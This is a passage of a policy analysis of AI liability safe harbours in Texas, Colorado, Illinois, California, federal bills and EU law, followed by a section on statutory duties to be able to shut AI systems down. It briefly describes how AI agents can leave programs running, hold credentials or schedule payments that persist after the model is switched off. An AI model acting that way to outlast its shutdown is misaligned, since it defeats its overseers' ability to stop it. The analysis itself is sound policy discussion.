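- testing, including red-teaming, in which testers try to make the system misbehave
- following guidelines from state agencies
- an internal review, if the company substantially complies with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework

Compliance with NIST's guidance therefore matters only for the last route. A company that follows the guidance fully but learns of its violation from the attorney general's letter has no defence under this clause, though it can still use the cure period.

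In another respect the clause is very generous, because it does not require the company to fix what it finds. A court would probably resist protecting a company that discovered an unlawful feature and left it running, but to refuse protection it would have to read in a condition that the legislature left out.

TRAIGA also presumes that every defendant used reasonable care "as required under this chapter". No other provision of the chapter mentions reasonable care, and most of the prohibitions depend on intent, so the presumption has almost nothing to apply to. An earlier draft of the law did impose duties of care, and the clause may be left over from that draft.

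The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a company could have cured but did not, and $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that cannot be cured.

### Colorado: a presumption that never applied

Colorado's AI Act, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), offered the most complete set of protections in any US state law on AI. It required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. A deployer had a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care if it ran a risk management programme, assessed its systems' impact and gave consumers the required notices.

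A company that had broken the law had a separate affirmative defence if it discovered the violation through feedback it had invited, adversarial testing or internal review, and then cured it. It also had to be otherwise in compliance with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, or with a recognised equivalent, and it bore the burden of proof. Both protections applied only against the attorney general, so a company could not have used either against a rejected job applicant who sued under existing discrimination law.

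The legislature replaced the Act before any of this took effect. The new law, SB 26-189, is due to apply from 1 January 2027, but that date may slip. The AI company xAI had sued to block the 2024 Act, and the attorney general agreed not to enforce either law until 14 days after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

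The new law drops the duty of reasonable care, and with it the presumption and the affirmative defence. Mondaq's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* points out that companies lose less than it seems, because the remaining duties are more clear-cut. A company needs a presumption when it cannot tell what "reasonable care" requires, but it can easily check whether it sent a rejected applicant an explanation within 30 days.

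The remaining protection is a cure period, which is stricter than the one in Texas. Under the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), the attorney general decides whether a cure is possible, and need not offer one to a company that broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. If a violation only comes to light during a case, a court may reduce the penalty if the company cures it within 60 days.

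From January 2028 the attorney general must report each year on how many cure periods the office offered and how many companies failed to fix their violations in time. These figures would show whether companies treat the cure period as a chance to break the law once without penalty. The whole cure clause, including this reporting duty, expires on 1 January 2030, so legislators will have only two reports.

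### Deemed compliance

Deemed compliance spares a company from meeting two sets of rules on the same subject. The simplest version depends on the type of company. Under Colorado's new law, insurers that are subject to the state's existing rules on algorithms count as compliant in their insurance business. This holds even if an insurer breaks those rules, in which case it answers to the insurance commissioner and not under the AI law. Texas sets a much harder test for banks. A federally insured bank is deemed to comply with TRAIGA's discrimination section if it complies with "all federal and state banking laws and regulations", and few large banks could be sure of meeting that condition at any given time.

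State laws on frontier models use deemed compliance to prepare for federal rules. Illinois SB 315, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the broadest clause. The state's emergency management agency must designate any federal laws, regulations or guidance that are at least as strict as the state's rules on incident reports, catastrophic risk and outside audits. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a developer that then declares it will rely on the federal regime counts as compliant with the matching state duties to the extent that it meets the federal ones.

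According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the equivalent clauses in California's SB 53 (now in force) and New York's RAISE Act (effective the same day as the Illinois law) cover only incident reporting. The firm reads the Illinois clause as requiring a federal standard to match the duties on risk assessment and audits as well. If this is right, the Illinois protection covers more but is harder to get. A federal rule on incident reports alone might satisfy the New York clause without protecting a developer in Illinois.

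A developer that chooses the federal route violates the Illinois law if it fails to meet the federal standard it chose. Suppose Harrow, the hypothetical developer with $6 billion of revenue, elects a federal rule that requires incident reports within 48 hours. If it reports an incident after 60 hours, it has broken Illinois law, even if the state's own deadline would have allowed more time. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

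A state can also defer to foreign rules. SB 3444, a separate Illinois bill that has not become law, would accept a developer's agreement to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act.

### Who checks the companies: California's SB 813

A safe harbour that depends on an outside audit is only as reliable as the auditor. California's SB 813, enacted and due to take effect on 1 January 2027, lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate qualified auditors as Independent Verification Organizations (IVOs).

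An applicant must submit its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the agency to consider at least whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, employs people with enough expertise, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. A company may pay an IVO reasonable market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and on relevant changes in its funding. The agency must also write procedures for ending a designation, for example if an IVO makes false statements in an audit report or has cybersecurity lapses.

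The statute gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to do this. An executive order that Governor Newsom signed on 18 September 2026 brought the deadline forward to 1 May 2027, as Mondaq reports, so California is unlikely to designate any IVOs before then. (Newsom signed AB 1405, the bill on registering auditors, on the same day as SB 813.)

The payment rule deals with the most obvious conflict of interest but leaves a subtler one. A developer can hire the IVO with the most lenient reputation, so an IVO that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient. The main check is the agency's power to withdraw a designation, which will work only if agency staff read the audits closely enough to notice lenient ones.

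SB 813 is also not yet a safe harbour against the regulator. It does not lower fines, require developers to hire an IVO, or oblige the attorney general to accept an IVO's findings. Its only legal benefit is in damages suits, where an audit counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence. The software industry group BSA called the framework premature, partly because California has no general requirement for companies to have their AI audited. According to CSIS, legislators amended SB 53 in July 2025 to require frontier developers to use outside evaluators, but later removed the requirement.

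BSA's objection is fair, but there is a case for building the auditing profession first, since a legislature that later rewards audits with a presumption will need trustworthy auditors. If the Californian organisations also meet Illinois's rules, the audits Illinois will require might give them their first steady work.

### One violation under three forms

Brackley is a hypothetical recruitment firm in a state that requires reasonable care against discrimination by AI systems. It follows the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, and its impact assessment is up to date. In March, a minor software update makes its CV-ranking tool mark down applicants with gaps in employment, which mostly hurts women returning from maternity leave. Brackley rejects 200 applicants because of this before one of them complains to the attorney general, who writes to the firm in September. Three weeks later, Brackley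 switches the feature off. The state's penalty is up to $10,000 for each applicant harmed, so the total could reach $2 million.

If the state has a Texas-style cure period, Brackley pays nothing because it acted within 60 days. It only has to document the repair and change its policies, whether or not it was careless between March and September. TRAIGA does not define a cure, so it is unclear whether Brackley must also reconsider the 200 applicants.

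Brackley's affirmative defence under Colorado's 2024 Act would probably fail. The firm fixed the fault and followed both frameworks, but it learned of the fault from the attorney general rather than through its own testing, its own review or feedback it had invited. If the attorney general proves that Brackley was careless, the firm will owe up to $2 million. The defence might have succeeded if the applicant had complained through a form on Brackley's website and the firm had acted on the complaint.

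Colorado's 2024 presumption puts the burden on the attorney general. If Brackley shows that its risk programme, impact assessment and notices were in order, the court presumes that it took reasonable care. An unread email from the software supplier, warning in March about the effect of the update, might be enough to rebut this. Without such evidence, Brackley would win even if it had taken four months to switch the feature off, a delay too long for a cure period to help.

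### The standard as a ceiling

The main objection to safe harbours is that a standard meant as a minimum turns into a maximum. Once a company meets it, further precautions cost money and earn no extra legal protection. The objection is stronger where companies help to write the standard, as they do in the European standards bodies and will in the working groups SB 813 requires, which must include engineers from competing AI companies. Standards also go out of date, and AI agents have changed a great deal since NIST first published its generative AI profile in July 2024.

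Supporters reply that many companies, especially small deployers, do far less than a safe harbour would require. A duty of "reasonable care" gives little guidance to a firm with no testing programme, whereas a published framework sets out what to do and a safe harbour gives the firm a reason to start.

Legislators can also make the ceiling less rigid. Texas law refers to the "most recent version" of the NIST profile, so the condition changes when NIST updates it. In the EU, a member state or the European Parliament can object to a harmonised standard, and the Commission can then withdraw it. Article 82 of the AI Act goes further. It lets a national authority demand action on a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, so following the standard in full does not end a developer's responsibilities.

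The NIST framework describes a process for governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks, but does not specify a level of safety. It can therefore hardly work as a ceiling and is a weak floor. A company can follow the process and still release a tool that discriminates, and lawyers could argue at length over whether the company "substantially complies".

The reply is most convincing for hiring and lending tools. People know how to test these for bias, and much of the harm probably comes from firms that do not test, so it is worth accepting less effort from the most careful firms to get more firms to meet the minimum. The reply is much weaker for frontier models. Only a few companies make them, most of these already have safety programmes, and the worst dangers may not yet be described in any standard. A strong presumption would then protect a developer that noticed such a danger and ignored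 it because the standard did not mention it.

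## Safe harbours against people who were harmed

Liability shields block or limit lawsuits by people who were harmed. US legislators have found them much harder to pass than cure periods or presumptions that work only against an attorney general. Of the three US texts below that began as shields, two have stalled, and the third became law only after the legislature removed the shield.

### What a victim must prove today

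Suppose a man with little knowledge of chemistry uses a model made by Harrow, the hypothetical developer with $6 billion in revenue, to plan a gas attack on a railway station. He kills 150 people and himself. The families sue Harrow because there is nobody else worth suing.

In most US states they could claim negligence. They would have to prove that Harrow owed them a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable developer would have been, and that this failure caused the deaths. Harrow may dispute the duty, but the other two points are even harder to prove. Harrow's test results and its reasons for releasing the model are in its own files. Harrow will also argue that the attacker's crime was the real cause, and that he could have found the recipe elsewhere. Courts often ask whether the crime was foreseeable, and a developer that tests its models for help with chemical weapons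 would struggle to argue that such an attack was not.

In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the difficulty to the laboratories' secrecy about their safety measures, testing and governance. They propose a common approach to safety documentation that draws on liability rules in fields such as nuclear energy and aviation software.

The families could also claim that the model was a defective product. They would then have to show that the product was unsafe, not that its maker was careless, although the difference is smaller than it sounds. To show a defective design, plaintiffs in many states must point to a reasonable alternative, such as a filter that would have refused the attacker's questions without making the model useless to chemistry students. They must also persuade the court that a model is a product, since product law developed around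 physical goods. The Future of Life Institute's *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026), a briefing from a group that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, argues that courts are unsure on this point and that developers exploit the doubt. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a product claim against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, but only over the app's design, not the ideas its chatbot expressed.

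A full shield would end both claims, however careless Harrow had been. The partial shields in recent bills still allow claims by victims who can prove recklessness, which roughly means that the company knew of a serious risk and went ahead anyway. That is much harder to prove than carelessness, since a company can be careless simply by failing to check for risks.

### Illinois SB 3444, clause by clause

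State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), on 4 February 2026. The bill is six pages long, and its main clause is the safe harbour.

The bill covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations or more than $100 million of compute. It protects them from liability for "critical harms", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage, that a frontier model caused or "materially enabled". The harm must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model acting with no meaningful human intervention and doing something that would be a crime if a person did it.

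This definition has odd effects. If the gas attack had killed or injured 99 people, their families could have sued Harrow for ordinary negligence. With 150 dead, the shield applies, so the developer is better protected after the worse disaster. If a hacker used the model step by step to shut down a hospital network, the attack would probably fall outside the definition because a human directed it, but the same attack by an agent acting on its own could fall inside.

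The developer loses protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. The bill does not settle who has to prove this, although the question would decide many cases. A court might well require the developer to prove it was not reckless, since the absence of recklessness is a condition of protection.

To earn the shield, the developer must also publish a safety and security protocol and a transparency report. The protocol includes a high-level summary of how the developer tests for critical harms, what thresholds it uses, how it reduces risks and how it protects unreleased weights. The transparency report, published when the model comes out, names the model and summarises the test results and the steps taken in response.

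The requirements are loose. The protocol must state "whether and how" the developer will use outside assessors, so the developer can comply by saying it will use none. The developer must have followed the protocol before releasing the model, but it doesn't have to follow it afterwards to keep the shield, even though the protocol must describe monitoring after release. The developer may redact both documents to protect trade secrets, proprietary information or the model's security, and no official reviews the redactions. It can skip both documents if it does not reasonably foresee any material difference in capability or risk between the new model and one it has already evaluated in a similar way.

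A developer with a similar protocol of its own can instead be deemed compliant in one of two ways. It can agree to be bound by the safety and security requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU AI Act. Or it can sign an agreement that gives a US federal agency access to its models for research and evaluation, and lets the government release information about its evaluations of publicly released models. A developer that signs the federal agreement must certify this to the state attorney general. Neither option requires the model to do well in any evaluation.

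A developer that takes either route counts as having complied with all of subsection (a), which includes the condition about recklessness as well as the two documents. Read literally, the bill would therefore protect even a reckless developer that signed a federal agreement. Its official synopsis suggests that the drafters meant to cover only the documents, and a court would probably read the bill that way.

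Two closing clauses weaken the bargain further. The Act would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements. Until then, a developer that complied with a "substantially similar" framework in another state would count as complying in Illinois. California requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, so Illinois would have given some of them protection in return for documents they already had to publish.

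### Who supported the bill, and what became of it

OpenAI testified for the bill in the spring. A spokesperson said the company supported "approaches like this" because they focused on reducing serious harm (Tolomia, 2026, *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*). Anthropic opposed the bill and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability", a slight overstatement, since the shield did not cover reckless developers.

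Legal scholars also criticised the bill. In *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026), Anat Lior of Drexel University points out that the law on highly dangerous activities typically ignores the defendant's state of mind, while this bill would have made it decisive. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection for meeting a very weak requirement. A poll by the Secure AI Project, whose policy director opposed the bill, found that 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability, though a question worded that way would probably get a similar answer about any industry.

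In April the bill's sponsor, Cunningham, thought it "highly unlikely" that the final version would include sweeping liability relief, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site that collected reporting on the bill. *It's just a bill* (Miller, 2026) reports that in May OpenAI told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that "we do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444". The company explained that it had backed the bill as a step towards harmonised national standards and had been silent on the shield. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text, which did not require any developer to publish anything. The protocol and the report were only conditions for receiving the shield, so without the shield very little of the bill remained.

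OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, the audit bill that Illinois enacted in July. Senators let SB 3444 miss its deadlines, and it went back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May without a recorded vote or amendment, according to its status page, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). It is formally pending and will lapse when the legislature's term ends in January 2027. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3590* (2026), a bill in the opposite direction, would let people bring product liability claims against AI developers. Both bills went to the committee on AI and social media on the same day in February.

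### The federal RISE Act: a shield with a professional in front

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* would protect the developer of an AI product from civil liability for errors that occur when a "learned professional", such as a doctor, lawyer or engineer, uses the product to serve a client. It does not deal with catastrophes. U.S. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the bill on 12 June 2025. It is still pending and, like the other federal bills, will lapse with this Congress.

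The developer would have to disclose far more than under the Illinois bill. Before deployment, it must publish a model card that describes the training data, tests and limitations. It must also publish a model specification, which covers the product's hidden instructions and the guidance for the people who rated its answers in training. The developer may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and must justify each redaction in writing. It must also tell professionals plainly about known failures and suitable uses.

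The developer has 30 days to update these documents after it releases a new version or discovers a serious new way the product fails. If it misses the deadline, it loses the immunity only for later harm that the missing update caused. The immunity does not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct. The bill would preempt state-law claims against a protected developer, except those based on fraud, knowing misrepresentation or use outside professional work.

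Lummis's announcement, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), denies that this is "blanket immunity", since professionals would still have to check what the system produces. Unlike under SB 3444, the client still has somebody to sue, and doctors usually carry insurance. But suppose a radiologist uses an AI tool sensibly, and the tool misses a tumour because its developer carelessly failed to test it on older scanners. The patient cannot recover from the radiologist, who was not negligent. Nor can the patient recover from the developer, which did not know of the fault, so its documents were accurate and it was not reckless.

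### SB 813: from immunity to a piece of evidence

An early version of California's SB 813, the law on independent verification organisations, dates from March 2025 and would have had the attorney general appoint private certifiers, then called multistakeholder regulatory organisations. If an AI model or application was certified by one of them when the injury occurred, the defendant would have had an affirmative defence to any claim for personal injury or property damage, except one for intentional misconduct.

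The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), a staff analysis for a hearing on 29 April, gives the example of a company that buys certified software for its self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If a car kills a pedestrian, the family could not sue the company or the developer. The bill's defence also covered reckless conduct, which made it broader than the one in SB 3444.

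At the committee's urging, the bill's author, Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption of due care that covered only developers. A victim could defeat the presumption with admissible evidence that the court found contradicted it. The legislature later dropped the presumption too. By July 2026 the summary in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) listed no protection from lawsuits.

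Only one sentence survives in the enacted text, in section 8898.4(b) as GovBuddy reproduces it. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, "the fact that an audit has been performed in accordance with a standard identified" under the new chapter of the code "is relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". Under the same section, failing to comply with a standard does not by itself create liability.

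The sentence is less helpful to companies than it looks. It refers only to the fact that an audit took place, so a victim could presumably use a bad audit report as freely as the developer could use a good one. It does not require the auditor to be one of the state's designated organisations. According to Mondaq, the phrase's meaning is unclear, but courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. BSA objected that the bill does not specify who identifies a standard, or how. It also feared that companies would feel pressed to buy audits defensively, and wanted the law to state that the lack of an audit does not imply negligence. The legislature did not adopt that request in full, so a plaintiff's lawyer may still ask a developer why it never hired an auditor.

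### Rules that make suing easier

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853) has been in force since December 2024 and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law. Under the directive, software, including AI systems, counts as a product whether the buyer installs it or uses it online, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer.

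A victim must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but need not show that the developer was careless. If the victim presents a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the victim shows that the product breached mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent that kind of damage. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim may only need to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

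Under the directive, breaking the AI Act's requirements could help a victim prove a defect, but following a harmonised standard does not defeat the claim, because the AI Act's presumption of conformity covers only the duties in that Act. Developers have some defences, including that the state of scientific knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. This defence could matter a great deal for frontier models, but member states may remove it. Only individuals can claim, and only for losses such as injury, damaged property and destroyed personal data, so a business cannot recover lost trade under the directive.

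A member state could not pass a law like SB 3444 for these claims, because the directive forbids national laws and contracts from limiting or excluding a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. The patient with the missed tumour would probably do better in Lyon than in Wyoming under the RISE Act, if the tool reached the market after the new rules began.

In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute published two model bills for US state legislators to introduce. One of them, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would classify a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. It would have to keep test results, logs and incident reports for at least six years, and if it could not produce them, the court could infer that they were unfavourable to it. Following a regulation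 or voluntary standard would not by itself defeat a claim, which is close to the European rule. The Act's definition of a frontier developer does not depend only on compute, so it could cover Linden, the small hypothetical company with published weights. If a stranger removed the safety training and someone died, Linden could not blame the stranger for a change that it should have known its release would enable.

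The institute's other bill, summarised in the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), would go further, but for fewer companies and only for very large harms. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would be strictly liable for catastrophic harm, meaning at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Under strict liability, victims need to prove only that the model caused the harm, not that the developer was careless or the model defective. For five years, developers that publish weights would be liable for foreseeable catastrophes caused by any copy or derivative. Deployers and end users would be exempt.

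This bill has the same threshold as Illinois's SB 3444, but with the opposite effect. Under SB 3444, families would have lost their negligence claim at the hundredth death, while under this bill they would no longer have to prove fault. Neither bill contains a good reason for the law to change so sharply between 99 deaths and 100.

Senator Marsha Blackburn's discussion draft of March 2026 would expose developers to negligence and strict liability claims, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026). Grande reported in *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (2026) that a House Democrat circulated a draft in October to make it easier to sue developers.

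### Would the developer take the precaution?

Suppose Harrow is about to release a model with a 4% chance of causing $1 billion of harm. Three more months of testing and repairs would cost $20 million and cut the chance to 1%, reducing the expected harm from $40 million to $10 million. Harrow ought to take this precaution, because society gains $30 million for $20 million, but whether Harrow does so depends on who pays for the harm.

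Assume for now that Harrow can pay any judgment, that courts make no mistakes, and that skipping the precaution is careless but not reckless. Assume also that publishing a protocol and report costs $1 million.

| Rule | Harrow's expected cost without the precaution | With it | Does Harrow take it? | Expected loss left with victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | $40 million | $20 million | Yes | $10 million |
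| Strict liability | $40 million | $30 million | Yes | None |
| Shield for publishing reports | $1 million | $21 million | No | $40 million |
| Shield for taking the precaution | $40 million | $20 million | Yes | $10 million |

Under negligence, a court would find it careless to skip a $20 million precaution that avoids $30 million of expected harm. Harrow would then owe the full $1 billion if the disaster happened, but it would owe nothing if it had taken the precaution. Under strict liability, Harrow pays for any disaster, so the precaution saves it $30 million in expected damages.

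The shield for publishing reports fails because the reports do not change the chance of a disaster. Once Harrow has published them, spending $20 million on the precaution brings it no legal benefit. SB 3444 works this way, and the RISE Act largely does too, although its disclosures might help a careful doctor avoid some errors. The exception for recklessness restores the incentive only if courts would find Harrow reckless in more than half of the cases where it skipped the precaution, since 50% of $40 million is $20 million. The shield also gives Harrow a reason not to commission a memo that estimates the risk at 4% and the cost of the repair at $20 million, because the memo would be excellent evidence of recklessness.

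A shield for taking the precaution works as well as a perfect negligence rule if victims can always prove their case, but in real courts they sometimes cannot. Suppose that families who have to prove carelessness succeed only 40% of the time. Harrow then expects to pay $16 million if it skips the precaution, which would cost $20 million. It therefore skips the precaution, and a shield for taking it does not change that decision.

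Now suppose that strict liability raises the families' chance of success to 80%, because they only have to prove the cause. Harrow expects to pay $32 million without the precaution and $28 million with it, including its cost, so it takes the precaution, though the margin is small. If the legislature also offers a shield to developers that take the precaution, Harrow expects to pay only $20 million with it and still $32 million without it. So the shield gives the strongest incentive when the law is harsh on developers that do not earn it. None of the texts above proposes that combination. SB 3444 and the RISE Act would have lowered liability without first raising it.

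The combination leaves victims to bear the remaining 1% risk themselves and gives Harrow no financial reason to take more care than the shield requires. If another $2 million would cut that risk from 1% to 0.5%, Harrow would spend it under strict liability to save $4 million in expected damages, but with the shield in place the spending would save it nothing.

### Do shields buy safety?

The case for shields is that a legislature can trade protection for precautions that companies would not otherwise take. The argument needs five premises:

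1. Under present law, developers take too few precautions.
2. Somebody can specify precautions that make a model safer.
3. Developers will pay for these precautions in return for protection.
4. Somebody can tell whether they have done so.
5. The safety gained is worth more than the safety lost when developers stop fearing lawsuits over everything else.

Developers plausibly take too few precautions, because it is hard for victims to prove fault. But as the 40% example shows, the weaker the threat of lawsuits, the less a company will do to escape it. Supporters can reply that companies care about more than expected damages. A trial is slow, expensive and embarrassing, and a firm may spend much more than its expected loss to avoid a small chance of ruin. This is probably true of large developers, which explains why they might accept a safe harbour with strict conditions and means that legislators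 don't need to offer them a lenient one.

Precautions are harder to specify for AI than they were for older dangerous industries. US law on nuclear accidents pairs strict liability with industry-funded insurance pools, which paid about $71 million after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Weil, quoted by PPC Land, says that scientists understand fairly well which rules prevent nuclear disasters, but that no such agreement exists for AI. Some measures are uncontroversial, such as testing whether models can help make biological weapons and guarding unreleased weights. A shield could require those measures, but, like a standard, it would not cover dangers that nobody had listed.

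Insolvent defendants are the biggest problem for the premise that developers will pay. If Linden has only $300 million, that is the most it can lose in a $1 billion disaster, so its expected damages without the precaution are $12 million rather than $40 million. It will not spend $20 million on the precaution to avoid them, even if doing so earns it a shield. In this example, a company needs at least $500 million in assets before perfectly enforced negligence law gives it a financial reason to take the precaution, and about $667 million under strict liability. The objection therefore counts against relying on lawsuits at least as much as against shields.

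Compulsory insurance is the usual answer, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI has suggested it. If Linden had to insure against the full $1 billion, a fair premium would be $40 million without the precaution and $10 million with it, and the $30 million difference would pay for the precaution. But the insurer would have to distinguish a 4% risk from a 1% risk, and insurers have little history of AI catastrophes to learn from. Bullock hopes that a duty to insure would push the industry to estimate the risks.

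Auditors check the precautions, and the first version of SB 813 shows how that can go wrong. Certifiers would have had the same reason to be lenient as the organisations in the final law. They would also have assessed their own independence from the industry, and the attorney general could not have amended their plans. A coalition of consumer and children's groups pointed out that a developer would have kept its defence if its certificate was valid on the day of the injury, even if the certifier was already withdrawing it. Closer state supervision would help. So would making certifiers share the liability that their certificates remove, although few auditors could afford to insure themselves against a $1 billion claim.

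California's trial lawyers suggested letting courts deal with the problem of weak auditors. Courts already consider whether a company followed industry standards, so a rigorous audit will influence a judge or jury and a weak one will not. The final SB 813 takes roughly this position. Developers get less certainty, which is a real drawback, but a court can examine the quality of the audit itself. A shield fixed in advance depends on the legislature having chosen good auditors years earlier.

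Lost evidence counts against the last premise, that the gain outweighs the loss. Lawsuits force companies to hand over internal documents, and much of what the public knows about tobacco and asbestos came out that way. If a shield ends a case at the start, those documents stay private, and the people who write the next safety standard can't learn from them what went wrong. An exception for recklessness helps less than it seems to, because victims usually need some facts about what the company knew before a court will let them see its files.

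Supporters can answer that disclosure can be a condition of the shield, as in the RISE Act, and that California, New York and Illinois all have incident reporting laws that don't depend on lawsuits. These would replace some of the lost evidence, but companies decide what to write in their incident reports and may leave out evidence that juries often want to see, such as an email from an engineer who objected.

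Another argument for limited protection is that liability can discourage developers from documenting risks. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, argues that liability after the fact is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse" for governing frontier AI, since society depends on developers to discover the risks of their own models. A developer that looks hard for dangers creates documents that will later be used against it. Ramakrishnan proposes regulating before harm occurs, with government bodies or neutral experts checking that developers investigate. A narrower rule would protect the investigation instead of the company. For instance, it could bar victims from using an internal risk study as evidence if the developer acted promptly on its findings and gave the study to a regulator. The victims could still sue, but Harrow would no longer have a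 reason not to write the memo.

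## The duty to be able to shut a system down

Liability gives a developer a financial reason to prevent harm, but a judgment years later cannot stop a model that is causing harm now. That takes a working shutdown mechanism. Several legislatures have considered requiring companies to maintain one at all times, whether or not an official ever orders them to use it.

### What there is to stop

A developer can halt a training run, in which thousands of chips adjust a model's weights for weeks or months. The software normally saves the weights at intervals, so a halt loses some hours of work but leaves the partly trained model on disk, and anyone with access could resume the run the next day.

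A developer can also stop inference, the process by which a finished model answers requests. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, a few commands may be enough. Cutting off one user is less drastic, but that user can open an account under another name or reach the model through a reseller.

A developer can easily disable an ability that comes from a tool attached to the model, such as a web browser or a program that runs code, but disabling one that is in the model's weights is much harder. For example, a developer that wants its model to stop helping with computer break-ins can filter such requests, but the filter will miss some of them and block some legitimate security work.

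Copies held by someone else are the hardest to stop. If a bank runs the model on its own machines under a contract, the developer can invoke the contract or disable the copy through a licence check, if it built one in. It can do neither for published weights on a stranger's computer or for stolen weights.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, are harder to shut down. An agent may have started programs on other machines or scheduled payments, and these can continue after the company shuts off the model. To stop an agent properly, the company must also cancel the agent's passwords and find whatever it has set running.

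The main texts differ in what a company must be able to stop and in who holds the switch.

| Text | What must be stoppable | Who holds the switch | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Training, and every model and derivative the developer controls | The developer | Dead |
| SB 53 (California), July 2025 amendment | Nothing: the developer would only disclose whether it could shut its models down | The developer, if it had one | Dropped before enactment |
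| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk system where it is in use | The deployer's staff | Enacted, applies from 2 December 2027 |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act, as introduced | AI control of a critical infrastructure facility | The facility's operator | Replaced by a weaker clause before enactment |
| AI Kill Switch Act (US) | Service to all users, or to chosen ones | The company that offers the service | Pending |
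| AI Emergency Button Act (US) | An advanced model sold in the US | The developer | Blocked in September 2026, formally pending |

### SB 1047: everything the developer controls

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), in the version that Governor Newsom vetoed, defined a "full shutdown" as stopping the training of a covered model and the running of all covered models and derivatives that the developer controlled. A covered model was one that had taken more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train. A derivative could be an exact copy, a copy with a little extra training, or a copy combined with other software. Closing a public service while leaving a copy running for the developer's own researchers would not have counted as a full shutdown.

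The drafters did not at first apply the words about control to every part of the definition. In the June 2024 version, the second item was "a covered model", whoever was running it. Read literally, this would have required a developer that had published its weights to have a way to stop copies run by other people. The staff analysis of that version, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), nevertheless assured open-source users that they could "rest easy knowing the models they download will not contain an immutable kill switch". That assurance became accurate when the final wording applied the control requirement to the second item as well.

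The June version also defined a full shutdown as stopping *any* of the three operations, and the final version changed this to *all* of them. A developer could therefore have complied with a single switch that turned off everything, with no means of stopping one model while the others ran. But another clause required the developer, when using the switch, to take into account the risk that stopping a model, or particular derivatives, would disrupt critical infrastructure. A developer with only a single switch would have had little way to act on that assessment.

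The developer had to be able to shut the model down before it began training. This makes sense because a model can cause trouble before release, especially if staff already use it for their own work, and because controls are easier to build in from the start than to add later. The developer also had to describe in detail the conditions under which it would carry out a full shutdown. This was arguably more useful than the ability to shut the model down. An engineer who sees something alarming at night needs to know whether it is serious enough to cut off every customer, and with written conditions, the engineer does not have to decide alone.

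From 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance each year. However, the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, an unsigned guide to the bill, notes that developers could choose how to perform a shutdown, and the bill required them to do it "promptly" without setting a time limit. If a company had no shutdown switch, but this had caused no harm and posed no imminent threat, the state could ask a court to order the company to build one but could not obtain a fine. If the missing switch contributed to harm, the fine for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the training compute, or roughly $42 million for Harrow, whose hypothetical training run cost about $417 million.

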